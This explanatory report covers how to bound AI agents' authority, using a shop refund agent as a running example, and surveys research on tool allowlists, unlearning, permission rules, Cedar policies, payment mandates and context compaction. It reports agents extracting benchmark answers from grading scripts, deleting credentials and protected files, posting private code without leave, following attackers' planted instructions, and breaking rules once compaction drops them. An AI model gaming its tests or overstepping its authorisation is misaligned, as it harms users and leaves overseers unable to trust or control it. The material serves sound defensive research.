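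Developers still have a strong reason to prefer the shell. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) gave two models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the same office tasks with different sets of tools. One benchmark has 174 tasks in a simulated software company, for which the researchers wrote a catalogue of 60 specialised tools. The other has 480 tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law. With only a shell, the models scored 21.8 to 24.5 percentage points higher on the first benchmark than with only the specialised tools, and 4.8 to 7.4 points higher on the second. They also used 19 to 72% fewer tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. Offering both the shell and the catalogue brought no detectable further gain.

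Mak and colleagues also tried a compromise in which the model writes small programs that can call only the catalogue's tools. This used fewer tokens than calling the tools one by one, but scored well below the shell. They recommend a shell when the operator can isolate it, and the compromise when security or compliance rules require a fixed catalogue.

During the same project's development, some agents with a shell found the benchmark's grading scripts in a public repository and extracted the answers. Others read the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of messaging the coworkers. The researchers then blocked access to the repository and encrypted the coworker files. Both fixes limited what the agents could access, while the models kept the skills that had made the shortcuts possible.

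The shell's advantage probably matters less to the shop than to a software company, because refunds need a few known operations, while the benchmark tasks vary widely and often cross several applications. In Goel's experiment, an allowlist that withheld unneeded tools cut out-of-scope runs from 4 in 10 to none. Completed tasks fell from 7 to 6, but a difference of one means little with so few runs. In a separate scenario, all 10 runs exposed secrets from the environment. After Goel removed the secrets, none did, and the agent still completed every task. Where an agent needs a shell, removing secrets from its environment may achieve much of what a narrow tool would.

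### Removing the ability itself

A more direct response to surplus ability is to use a model that lacks it. Training a small model only on refund conversations would be the simplest way to get one, but is unlikely to work. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on specialised instruction data alone. The models scored nearly 0% because they never acquired basic language, so a specialist model seems to need general training first.

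Sasaki and colleagues therefore started with general models and tried to remove their non-medical abilities. They trained each model on medical data while pushing its predictions on other text, which the model itself had generated, towards random guessing. Their largest model, with 7 billion parameters, kept most of its medical accuracy (47.5%, down from 50.6%), while its score on school mathematics problems fell from 71% to below 1%. The training was also meant to remove the model's ability to answer harmful requests, but this was easy to undo. After further training on only 400 general examples, about 40% of attempts to extract such answers succeeded.

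The effects of newer methods are harder to undo. After deliberate retraining, *RepSelect* (2026) still reduced the probability of unwanted answers 4 to 40 times as much as the best rival method did. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed within 1–2% of the original.

Developers can also intervene earlier, by filtering a subject out of the training data. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with regular training steps that pushed the model away from medical text. With a model of about a billion parameters, an attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to restore the model's ability to predict such text, about twenty times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. But 2.09 million is still only about 0.01% of the tokens used in the model's original training. The treatment also made the model somewhat worse at biology, the closest subject the researchers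 wanted to keep.

Filtering is expensive when customers need different abilities, because each combination requires its own model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that puts knowledge of each sensitive subject in a separate module, which the operator can switch off. One training run replaced five filtered models at a fifth of the cost, and the method worked in models of up to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues have not established whether it works for the largest models, or whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

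They also warn that wanted and unwanted abilities may be impossible to separate cleanly when they overlap. *Position* (2026) derives this problem from the definition of unlearning. If certain documents helped a model learn a useful skill, then making the model equivalent to one that never saw those documents must also remove whatever part of the skill came from them.

For the refund agent, overlap is a bigger obstacle than fragility. Customers cannot retrain the shop's model, so it hardly matters how quickly retraining would restore a skill. But refunding 900 euros takes the same skill as refunding 90, so removing skills cannot enforce a shop rule that treats the two refunds differently.

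Removing an ability makes more sense when the answer itself is dangerous, as with instructions for making a pathogen, because a user can follow them without the agent's tools. Even then, developers may prefer to control access. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic released one underlying model as two products in June 2026. The public version, Claude Fable 5, passes flagged requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, while vetted security professionals get Claude Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity safeguards. The capabilities remain in the model and the safeguards only block access to them, although the headline of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) suggests otherwise. According to ITPro, Anthropic had earlier experimented with reducing cybersecurity abilities while training Claude Opus 4.7.

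## Writing the envelope down

Before an operator can restrict an agent's tools or network access, someone has to write down which actions are authorised. For the refund agent, the shop has four options, from loose to strict:

- **A written scope:** a paragraph in the system prompt or in a policy document, such as "Refund up to 100 euros to customers in the EU".
- **Allow, ask and deny rules:** a fixed answer for each kind of action. The agent may always read orders, must ask before it pays, and may never change access rights.
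- **A policy language:** rules in a formal notation, which a program evaluates for each tool call.
- **A signed mandate:** a record of what a person has authorised, with a digital signature that outsiders can check.

A written scope can cover anything words can express, including "pass possible injury claims to a colleague". Its weakness is that the model both interprets the limit and decides whether to comply. The stricter forms take that decision away from the model, but they cover only what their authors managed to express.

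### Allow, ask and deny

Coding agents already use rules of this kind. According to Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Claude Code applies them to tools, commands, file paths and web domains. Such rules suit programmers, and Yan wanted to know whether people who aren't programmers could write useful rules about consequences, such as "never delete anything".

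To enforce a rule about consequences, a system must identify which tools have those consequences. Yan's prototype uses a language model to label each tool from its name, description and inputs. In a simulation of "never" rules, the labels let through 14% of the tools that a rule should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. For the experiment with users, Yan replaced the model's labels with fixed ones that a researcher had checked.

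In that experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of them. The other seven were **overreach**, meaning actions the user had not authorised, which the assistant took without an attacker's involvement. For example, it bought a $25 airport lounge pass and read private messages. One group approved or refused every action. A second decided only on the actions that a reviewing model referred to them. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

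The standing rules gave the weakest protection. The group that used them blocked about 40% of the overreach, while the group that judged every action blocked about 60%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point difference between the standing-rules group and the group with the reviewing model was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

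Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which left those decisions for later. Those rules sent 199 of the 245 overreach actions back to the participants, who approved 133 of them. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

However, the "ask" rules can't explain the whole result, since people in the comparison group also had to decide on every action. People with standing rules approved more of the overreach they saw, 66.8% against 40.3% in the comparison group. If they had approved only 40.3%, they would have blocked about 61% of all overreach, as much as the comparison group did. Yan could not identify why they approved more. Perhaps having set a rule made the later prompts feel safer, but the experiment did not test this.

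Broad categories were part of the difficulty, because "never spend money" would also have blocked the airport ride that the user wanted. But 23 of 35 participants still chose "ask" for private data, even though every private-data action that day was overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing the user wanted. The participants did not know which actions were coming, and no real money or data was at stake. Yan suggests that software could learn from repeated answers and propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one recipient.

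### Conditions that a program can evaluate

A policy language allows narrower rules than "allow" or "never". One example is Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services, in which the refund agent's envelope could look like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refunds",
  action == Action::"pay_refund",
  resource
) when {
  context.customerInEU &&
  context.orderDataAgeMinutes < 60 &&
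  context.staffOnDuty &&
  context.amount <= 100 &&
  context.refundedToday + context.amount <= 2000
};
```

The rule permits a refund if all five conditions hold, and Cedar denies anything that no rule permits. But the rule does not check whether the customer asked for this refund, or whether the agent looked at the right order.

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose a fuller description. They define a **delegation envelope** as the set of available actions that satisfy four predicates, which are conditions that are either true or false of an action. If *E* is again the set of executable actions, the envelope is:

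D = { a ∈ E : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) }

The symbol ∧ means "and", so an action must pass all four:

- **Semantic (σ):** it is what the user asked for. The customer wants money back for this jug, not a replacement.
- **Evidentiary (ε):** it rests on admissible information. The order data are fresh, and the agent has read the current refund policy.
- **Procedural (π):** the agent followed the permitted method. It looked up the order before it paid, and it paid through the payment tool.
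- **Institutional (ι):** the agent has the authority. The customer is in the EU, the amount is at most 100 euros and staff are on duty.

The agent acts alone inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and escalates the case or abstains outside it. The definition doesn't establish where the boundary lies, because an action either belongs to a set or does not. In an example about rebooking a business trip, Armesto and Kolb want the agent to ask about a fare increase close to the limit, but their sample policy lets it act alone on increases up to 200 and escalates anything higher. A policy author who wants the agent to ask at 190 has to add a range of increases that require asking.

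A second version of the definition allows for doubt, because a language model often has to judge whether a predicate holds. The agent may act only if the probability that all four predicates hold reaches a threshold α, which never falls as the severity R of the action rises:

Pr[ σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) ] ≥ α(R(a))

Suppose the shop sets the threshold at 0.95 for refunds up to 50 euros and at 0.99 above that. If the software estimates a probability of 0.97 for a request, the agent may pay a refund of 40 euros but not one of 90 euros, even though 90 euros is below the limit for a single refund.

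High thresholds are hard to reach because the probability covers all four predicates together. If each holds with probability 0.99, independently of the others, all four hold with probability 0.99⁴, or about 0.96. For a joint probability of 0.99, each would need a probability of about 0.9975. Software can check the amount exactly, so most of the doubt concerns what the customer meant. An overconfident model would therefore pass the threshold in exactly the cases the threshold is meant to block.

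A sequence of steps can fall outside the envelope even if each step is inside it. If a shop limits each refund to 100 euros and a customer is owed 140, the agent can pay 70 euros twice without breaking the limit, so the shop also needs a limit on the total refunded per order. Armesto and Kolb include such constraints on sequences. In their example, a firm lets an employee draft a payment or approve one, but not do both in one workflow.

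They also propose measuring how much an envelope changes when someone rewords it without changing the meaning. If the original wording authorises 100 refunds and a paraphrase authorises only 90 of them, the two versions disagree on 10 of 100, so the stability is 0.9. The measure would be useful for policies that a language model translates into rules. The framework includes hypotheses and a benchmark design, but no experiment yet.

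### Conditions for entering, staying and leaving

The delegation envelope tests one action at one moment. An agent on a long task also needs conditions for when it may start, what must remain true while it works and when it has to hand over control. In *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) specify these conditions separately for automated vehicles. Their "value-aligned ODD" also lists which goals the vehicle may trade off against each other without asking.

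In their motorway example, the vehicle may balance lower emissions, a shorter journey and smoother traffic as it sees fit, under these conditions:

- **Entry:** it does not plan to leave the motorway within the next 60 seconds.
- **Invariant:** it is on the motorway in normal traffic, does not plan to leave within 30 seconds, and is still heading for the same destination.
- **Exit for a decision:** if it predicts with 85% confidence that the journey will take over 20% longer, which is the tolerance the driver has set, it asks the driver what to do.
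- **Exit for control:** if it predicts with 70% confidence that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds, it transfers control.

The automation needs 60 seconds of motorway ahead to start but only 30 to continue, so a small change in the estimate does not switch it on and off. The confidence levels for leaving the envelope work in the opposite direction from Armesto and Kolb's thresholds. An agent should be very sure before it pays but needs to be only moderately sure to stop.

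Each exit condition also specifies who or what takes over, which may be the driver, a remote operator, an oversight system or another value-aligned ODD with different priorities. The vehicle estimates the latest time an answer would still be useful and prepares a fallback manoeuvre in case none comes.

The shop could let the refund agent open a case only if an employee will be on duty for at least the next 30 minutes, and continue a case only if an employee will be on duty for at least the next 10. When less than 10 minutes remain, that employee receives the open cases. Requiring only "staff on duty" doesn't specify what happens to a half-finished refund at closing time.

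Rakow and colleagues have not built such a vehicle. They leave open how often it may sacrifice a goal before it counts as misaligned, and "normal traffic" still needs a formal definition.

### Compiling a written policy into rules

Most organisations already have their policies in prose, and few employees can write Cedar. A language model can translate the prose into rules for a **gate**, a program that checks each tool call before it runs. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured the errors in this kind of translation in *NOMOS*.

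They used the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written policy. Their compiler, also named NOMOS, works in four passes:

1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules of the form "block when this condition holds". It must choose the condition from a fixed list, and it repeats the work five times so that a majority vote can remove unstable results.
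3. A program checks every candidate against the list of tools and their inputs, then repairs or rejects the defective ones.
4. A program writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence it came from.

A person has to prepare the list of conditions once for each field of use. Earlier, when the model could phrase rules freely, it inverted some of them, so they blocked what the policy permitted. This error disappeared with the fixed list.

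Other defects remained. The clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked all tools until the customer had logged in, including the two tools that perform the login. No conversation could have got past it. The third pass found defects in 36.7% of the airline candidates and 13.2% of the retail candidates:

| Defect | Effect if enforced | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
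| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | Deadlock | 0 | 4 |
| A confirmation rule covers tools that only read | Customers must approve every lookup | 5 | 0 |
| The rule needs an input that the tool lacks | The check never works properly | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool can satisfy the condition | Permanent block | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers all tools without a proper scope | Unrelated tools are subject to it | 11 | 2 |
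| **Total** | | **29 of 79** | **7 of 53** |

Removing duplicates and unstable candidates left 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. To see what the checks contributed, Yu and colleagues ran the compiler on a separate set of candidates with all checks off. It produced 14 airline rules, 8 of which could not function, and 5 retail rules, 3 of which could not function. A larger commercial model made two of the same kinds of mistake, so a better translator doesn't remove the need for checking.

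These checks find rules that cannot work, but they miss working rules that misstate the policy. A telephone company's policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they are legitimate. Yu and colleagues caught this error by replaying the rules over recordings of an agent that ran without a gate. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

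One mistake passed both tests. The compiler turned "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that also blocked cabin upgrades, which another part of the airline's policy allows. The hand-written rules that Yu and colleagues used for comparison contained the same error.

Other compilers use more complex methods. VeriGuard, for example, proves that generated policy code meets a formal contract. This gives a stronger guarantee, but someone must supply a correct contract for each policy. NOMOS is simpler, but only its rules have been published, not its compiler.

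### What the compiled rules achieved and what they cost

Yu and colleagues gave the agent its policy as text in both conditions and added the gate in one. They counted violations using the separate, hand-written rules. With the gate, the share of the airline agent's database changes that broke at least one of those rules fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. In retail, it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

Much of the airline figure depends on one clause, which requires the customer's explicit confirmation before a change. If a single "yes" may cover several announced changes, the starting rate falls from 66.3% to 36.8%. The airline agent also made 116 changes under the gate instead of 353, because the gate refused the rest. The retail agent made about as many changes with the gate as without it.

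The airline agent succeeded more consistently even though it made fewer changes. Its chance of succeeding in all three of three attempts rose from 23% to 37%, since it could still find a permitted solution after a mistake was blocked. The retail agent's success showed no reliable change. Both agents ran on a small open model, Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, started worse on the airline tasks and improved just as clearly, from 86.9% to 7.1%. Stronger models may break fewer rules to begin with.

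Most of the remaining violations came from gaps in the translation. Of the 40 in retail, 21 broke two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. Such gaps are easy to overlook because a missing rule never causes an error message.

The loss in usefulness appeared on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and banking tasks that also tests whether attackers can redirect an agent by hiding instructions in what it reads. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a page of policies for each of its four parts. The table shows how many ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack, and how many attacks succeeded. The losses are calculated from unrounded figures.

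| Tasks | Completed without the gate | With the gate | Loss in points | Successful attacks, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% | 5.0 | 10.0% → 3.6% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% | 8.3 | 46.5% → 0% |
| Workspace | 87.5% | 65.0% | 22.5 | 7.3% → 0% |
| Slack | 90.5% | 14.3% | 76.2 | 70.5% → 0% |

The travel and banking losses are small enough to be chance, given only 20 and 16 tasks, but the Slack loss is too large for that. A typical task in Slack, a workplace messaging service, is to summarise an article that a colleague posted and send it to the team. The main rule permits the agent to write only to targets that the user has named. This excludes any link or channel that the agent finds by reading, whether a colleague or an attacker put it there.

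More than half of the Slack loss came from repairing a single rule. Before the repair, the rule depended on an input that most of the tools lacked, so it never blocked those tools. The agent completed 57.1% of its tasks, but 15 of 105 attacks succeeded. After the repair, the agent completed 14.3% of its tasks and no attacks succeeded.

No attacks succeeded in banking, but in 8 of 288 runs the agent still sent money in response to an attacker's instruction. It paid someone already in the account's history, which the written policy allowed.

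The refund agent is probably closer to banking than to Slack. A refund should go to the card that paid for the order, so a rule can set the destination from the shop's own records without blocking legitimate refunds. An agent that answers open-ended requests from the shop's staff would be closer to Slack.

### Compiling into Cedar

NOMOS has its own format for rules. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used a language model to write rules in Cedar instead, so that security engineers could audit them with existing tools. Their software derives a list of valid actions and inputs from the agent's tool definitions. The model then drafts rules from the agent's instructions and policy documents. A conventional program checks the draft for syntax errors, contradictions and rules with no effect, and a language model judges whether the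 rules match the original text. The draft goes back for revision until it is good enough.

They tested this on recorded runs of agents that work with medical records, under an artificial policy of 88 rules. Other researchers had already coded 23 of those rules by hand as safeguards for some of the agents. The Cedar rules would still have blocked 167 of 300 runs by agents with those safeguards on ordinary tasks, and 42 of 49 on tasks designed to provoke violations. Some of the Cedar rules came from the earlier researchers' software, not the policy text.

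Mondl and colleagues interpret the high rates as wider coverage of the policy, but they measured how many runs the rules would stop, not whether an agent could still do its job under them. The rules blocked 85 of the 86 ordinary runs in which the agent tried to write to a record. Two of the rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to obtain confirmation before any write. These requirements are sensible in a clinic, but a rule set that stops nearly every write is not yet usable. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers respond to overly strict policies by turning the protection off.

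Cedar also does not store earlier requests, so another program has to supply the day's total for the refund rule above. The same applies to any condition about the sequence of steps, such as looking up an order before paying.

### Signed mandates for purchases

The shop can enforce its rules on its own agent, but a purchase also involves a merchant and a payment provider, who have no reason to trust a stranger's agent or its developer. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, lets them check a **mandate**, a signed digital record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy and how it may pay.

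Suppose the customer in Lyon wants to replace the broken jug once the price falls below 40 euros, and her own shopping agent is to buy it while she is away. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, this works as follows:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates. The checkout mandate states what it may buy, and the payment mandate sets the budget and the permitted means of payment.
2. The customer reads and signs them on a "trusted surface", a screen that must not run on a language model. The mandates contain the agent's public key, which ties them to this agent, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
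3. When the price drops, the shop signs the details of the order. The agent signs two "closed" mandates, which a cryptographic fingerprint binds to that exact order.
4. The shop compares the order with the customer's conditions. The provider of her card details does the same for the payment. Both must use conventional code for this, and either can refuse.

If the customer is present, she signs the closed mandates herself and the open ones are unnecessary. The agent may not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one, so that it can't make several purchases on one authorisation. AP2 relies on the shopping agent to follow this rule, although it otherwise treats the agent as a potential attacker, so a payment provider would be wise to keep its own record of used mandates.

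When Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for authentication standards, it explained that version 0.2 introduced purchases without the user present. The alliance announced the donation on 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026). Older descriptions, such as *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), call the original records the "intent mandate" and "cart mandate".

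A mandate can contain only conditions that a program can evaluate. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets for at most $1,000, close to the main stage. The price is easy to check, but "close to the main stage" has to become something like a list of seating blocks. AP2 requires an evaluation method for every new type of condition. The specification doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants, but the agent must repeat its understanding of the order before the user signs. A merchant who finds the request too vague can also require the user to come back and confirm.

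*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) points out that signing a mandate does not make the information behind it true. If a seller's page describes a plastic jug as glass, the agent may repeat the description, the customer may approve it, and every signature will be valid.

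## How well limits stated in natural language hold

The shop can turn most of its refund limits into Cedar rules or build them into the payment tool, but "pass possible injury claims to a colleague" has to remain a sentence in the system prompt. This is a **natural-language limit**, which exists only as words in the agent's instructions. In experiments published in 2026, agents kept to such limits anywhere from nearly always to hardly ever, depending mostly on whether the limit was explicit and whether it was still in the text that the model received.

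### How a limit reaches the model

Before each step, the harness assembles one long text from the system prompt, the user's request, and earlier tool calls with their results. The model processes this text and produces the next tool call. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, write the step as:

aₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ)

Here Hₜ is the working context at step t, aₜ is the next action, and π is the model's policy, which gives each possible action a probability given Hₜ. An instruction such as "never refund more than 100 euros" is part of Hₜ. It makes a 140-euro refund much less likely, but the model can still produce one.

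A model treats a limit stated in natural language as evidence about what to do next and weighs it against other evidence. A customer's plea, a deadline or an error that blocks the permitted route can all favor crossing the limit. Access controls don't involve this weighing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* that conventional software strictly separates permitted from forbidden operations, whereas an agent has to infer which are permitted from language that is often ambiguous.

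### Explicit and implied limits

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, asked Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 to tidy a folder of five files. It deleted all five: two rubbish files, two project files, and `.env.old`, which held the only copy of the credentials for the live system.

The scenario comes from their benchmark, OverEager-Gen. An action counts as overreach if the prompt doesn't authorise it, even implicitly, and it either changes something or reads a file that the scenario marks as sensitive. Each scenario contains traps, such as deleting `.env.old`, and a program checks the record of the run to see whether the agent set any off. Qu and colleagues included a scenario only if an agent could finish the task without setting off any trap and a scripted reckless agent set off traps that a scripted cautious one avoided.

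To isolate the effect of stating the limit, they wrote 76 scenarios in two versions. The versions were identical except that one included a block of text on the scope of the user's consent. Both ran in Claude Code with three models:

| Model | Overreach with the scope stated | Overreach without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

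All three differences are statistically significant. Qu and colleagues conclude that a benchmark that spells out the scope measures whether an agent can match its actions to a text, and so hides how badly the agent infers limits for itself. The results also give operators a good reason to write the limits down.

The effect was much weaker in the main set of 500 scenarios, which also varied the wording of the request, the files, the distractions and the traps. With GLM-4.6 in Claude Code, the agent overreached in 14.4% of the scenarios that left the scope unstated, 12.2% of those with a hint in a README file, and 11.8% of those that explicitly put something out of scope. These differences could easily be chance. A rough calculation from the sample sizes puts the effect of an explicit limit between a 5-point increase in overreach and a 10-point decrease, which is consistent with a modest benefit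 but not with one of 17 points.

Qu and colleagues treat the result from the 76 pairs, whose scenarios are sensitive to wording, as an upper bound. Results on this set were also less stable. With a different random seed, MiniMax-M2.7 overreached in 6.6% of the scenarios without a stated scope instead of 21.1%.

Explicit limits sometimes failed outright. In one scenario that stated what was out of scope, an agent deleted a whole folder, including a README marked "do not delete" and a database script that the fictional company needed for compliance. The automatic check for overreach is somewhat too strict, though. In a sample of 50 runs, it flagged 25. Human reviewers agreed with 19 of those and found no overreach that it had missed.

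### Differences between harnesses

The main set produced about 7,500 runs across 15 combinations of four harnesses and six models. OpenHands, which Qu and colleagues classify as a harness that asks before continuing, had overreach rates of 0.2 to 4.5%, depending on the model. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which they call permissive, had rates of 5.4 to 27.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% in OpenHands to 27.7% in Claude Code. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than the others, so its agents did not stay in scope simply by doing less.

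Confirmation prompts cannot explain the difference in overreach, because Qu and colleagues had switched them off so that the runs could proceed unattended. The difference must come from something else in the harness, perhaps its default instructions or the way it organises the agent's steps, but the experiment does not identify the cause.

*SNARE*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, reversed the ranking of harnesses. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 tasks across four harnesses and five models and found overreach in 19.5% of the tasks. This time OpenHands had the highest average rate, 36.2%, and its rate with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 42.8%. The other three harnesses averaged between 11.2% and 16.1%.

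Much of the reversal probably comes from how SNARE measures overreach. It flags any run that leaves a file added or deleted, even if the user would have accepted the change. It also searches for failures. A program draws on a pool of 1,000 scenarios and steers each combination of harness and model towards the kinds that have already caused overreach. It then adds pressure, such as "ASAP, demo in 5 minutes" or a stray file containing a cloud password. Sometimes it adds "Feel free to clean up anything else", which a user's agent could reasonably read as permission. Qu and colleagues therefore call the SNARE figures elicitation rates, not estimates of how often overreach occurs in ordinary work.

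SNARE's 26 most reliable scenarios triggered on at least 80% of the combinations that tried them. Five that explicitly denied permission triggered every time, but so did five that explicitly granted it. This suggests that the rule about added and deleted files, rather than disobedience of explicit limits, produced many of these results.

### When nobody states the limit

A user asks an agent to find out why a program won't compile and to consult a forum. The agent posts some of the user's private code in a forum reply from the user's account, then reports the correct fix. The user had neither forbidden nor authorised the post.

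Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, AuthorizationBench, from cases like this one. They describe each case by an "authorization contract", written 𝒜 = (I, C, O), with three parts:

- **Instruction (I):** what the user asks for, in ordinary language.
- **Completion criteria (C):** outcomes that count as finishing the task. Meeting any one of them is enough.
- **Out-of-authorization actions (O):** particular actions that go beyond the request, such as posting in the forum.

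The agent receives the instruction but not the list of forbidden actions, and Zhang and colleagues checked that nothing else in the environment revealed the list. The forbidden actions remain technically possible in the sandbox. After each run, a language model reviews the whole record and judges separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it took a forbidden action. A human reviewer agreed with all 100 sampled verdicts on task completion and 97 of 100 on forbidden actions.

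The benchmark expands 44 documented incidents into 286 tasks in ten fields, from travel to health care. Four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, attempted every task, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 10.5% for the best of the 24 configurations to 26.6% for the worst. Because 118 of the tasks contain text planted by an attacker, not all of these cases are overreach in the strict sense.

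Agents overstepped their limits about as often in runs that completed the task (19.1%) as in runs that didn't (19.7%). If the shop tracked only how many refund cases its agent resolved, it couldn't tell how often the agent overstepped.

More reasoning made almost no difference on average (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort), but the effect varied by model. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5 got worse, from 16.2% to 19.6%.

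Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence that the agents they tested were more careful when overstepping would cause direct harm, such as a financial loss or a privacy breach. They compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the forbidden action caused such harm. The agents overstepped in 17.9% of the runs with direct harm and 20.8% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance.

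Another 87 pairs varied the source of the pressure. In the malicious version, an outsider had planted text that either ordered the forbidden action or forged an approval for it. In the benign version, the pressure came from ordinary circumstances, such as a vague request, a permitted route that took more steps than a shortcut, or someone without authority making the action sound reasonable. The agents overstepped in 23.5% of the benign runs and 17.6% of the malicious ones (p = 0.002). Zhang and colleagues don't establish why. Part of the reason may be that developers have put much effort into training models to recognise planted commands, whereas an inconvenient procedure contains nothing suspicious to recognise.

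Agents could also ask questions of a user simulated by another language model, and they did so before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and 21.6% of the rest. The association between asking questions and overstepping less often persisted after adjustment for model, harness, reasoning effort and field.

This does not prove that asking prevents overreach. Zhang and colleagues did not assign agents to ask or not to ask, so more careful agents may both ask more and overstep less. In 214 of the 313 runs that contained both a question and a forbidden action, the agent overstepped before it first asked. The simulated user also had instructions to refuse every forbidden action that an agent proposed. Real people are more lenient, as the approvals in Yan's experiment showed.

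Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration. The agent overstepped at least once in 175 of the 720 combinations of task and configuration (24%). If it had overstepped at random in a fifth of runs, nearly half of the combinations would have included at least one failure. The failures therefore seem to cluster on particular tasks, which helps testers because an agent that oversteps once on a task is likely to do so again.

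### When the limit drops out of memory

Even an explicit limit can influence the model only while it remains in the context. On a long task, the harness eventually has to make room through **compaction**, which replaces older history with a shorter version, usually a summary the model writes. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that harnesses typically do this when the context window is 90 to 95% full. The complete history may still exist in storage, but the agent acts only on the shortened version from then on (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026).

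Salle and colleagues examined 44 real sessions in which people worked with a coding agent. Before compaction, the users had set 269 requirements, and the next summary omitted 19% of them. The losses were very uneven:

| What the user specified | Omitted from the next summary |
|---|---|
| Features to build | 6.2% |
| How the agent should work | 35.9% |
| What the agent should not do or touch | 36.8% |

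Their explanation is that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it needs a prohibition only to continue correctly. Features are also easier to recover than prohibitions, because the agent can look at the files it has already written, while "don't touch the billing code" may exist only in the conversation. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) adds that an ordinary summariser has no signal for which sentences are safety rules.

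Summaries can omit rules even when the prompt asks for them. In a separate test, Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, and the prompt for each summary explicitly requested any constraints that should persist. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a rule that is dropped seldom comes back. Models differed widely, with summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.73 rules on average and those by Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.51.

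*Lost in Context Compaction* (Salle et al., 2026) reported heavier losses in tests of mostly open-weight models. Only about 17% of users' side constraints, such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm", survived compaction. When an agent deleted emails from its user's inbox in February 2026, the user blamed a similar loss.

A missing rule does not always lead to a violation. In the rebuilding test, the agents that cheated began doing so before the first summary, so the lost rules cannot explain why they started. Researchers have to control whether a rule is lost to find out whether losing it changes behaviour.

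Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, then a series of routine steps, and finally a request that broke the rule. While the rule was in the context, no model complied. After the context had been compacted into a summary once, they complied in 30% of runs. In a closer check of 81 runs with compaction, agents broke the rule in none of the 18 runs where the summary kept it and in 40% of the 63 where the summary dropped it. Chen kept the summaries very short, which makes losing the rule more likely. When the permitted length fell from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%.

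Rules specific to an organisation were the most vulnerable. After compaction, violations of these rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Training already makes models reluctant to break general norms, but a model can learn only from its context that a particular shop caps refunds at 100 euros.

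The rule's location also matters. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved, but an increase of 50 points when it was in a user's message and 45 in a memory entry. The refund agent's standing limits are in its system prompt, so they would be fairly safe in a harness of that kind. If a manager types "no refunds on order 4417 until I've spoken to the courier" in the middle of a long session, that instruction is at much greater risk of being violated.

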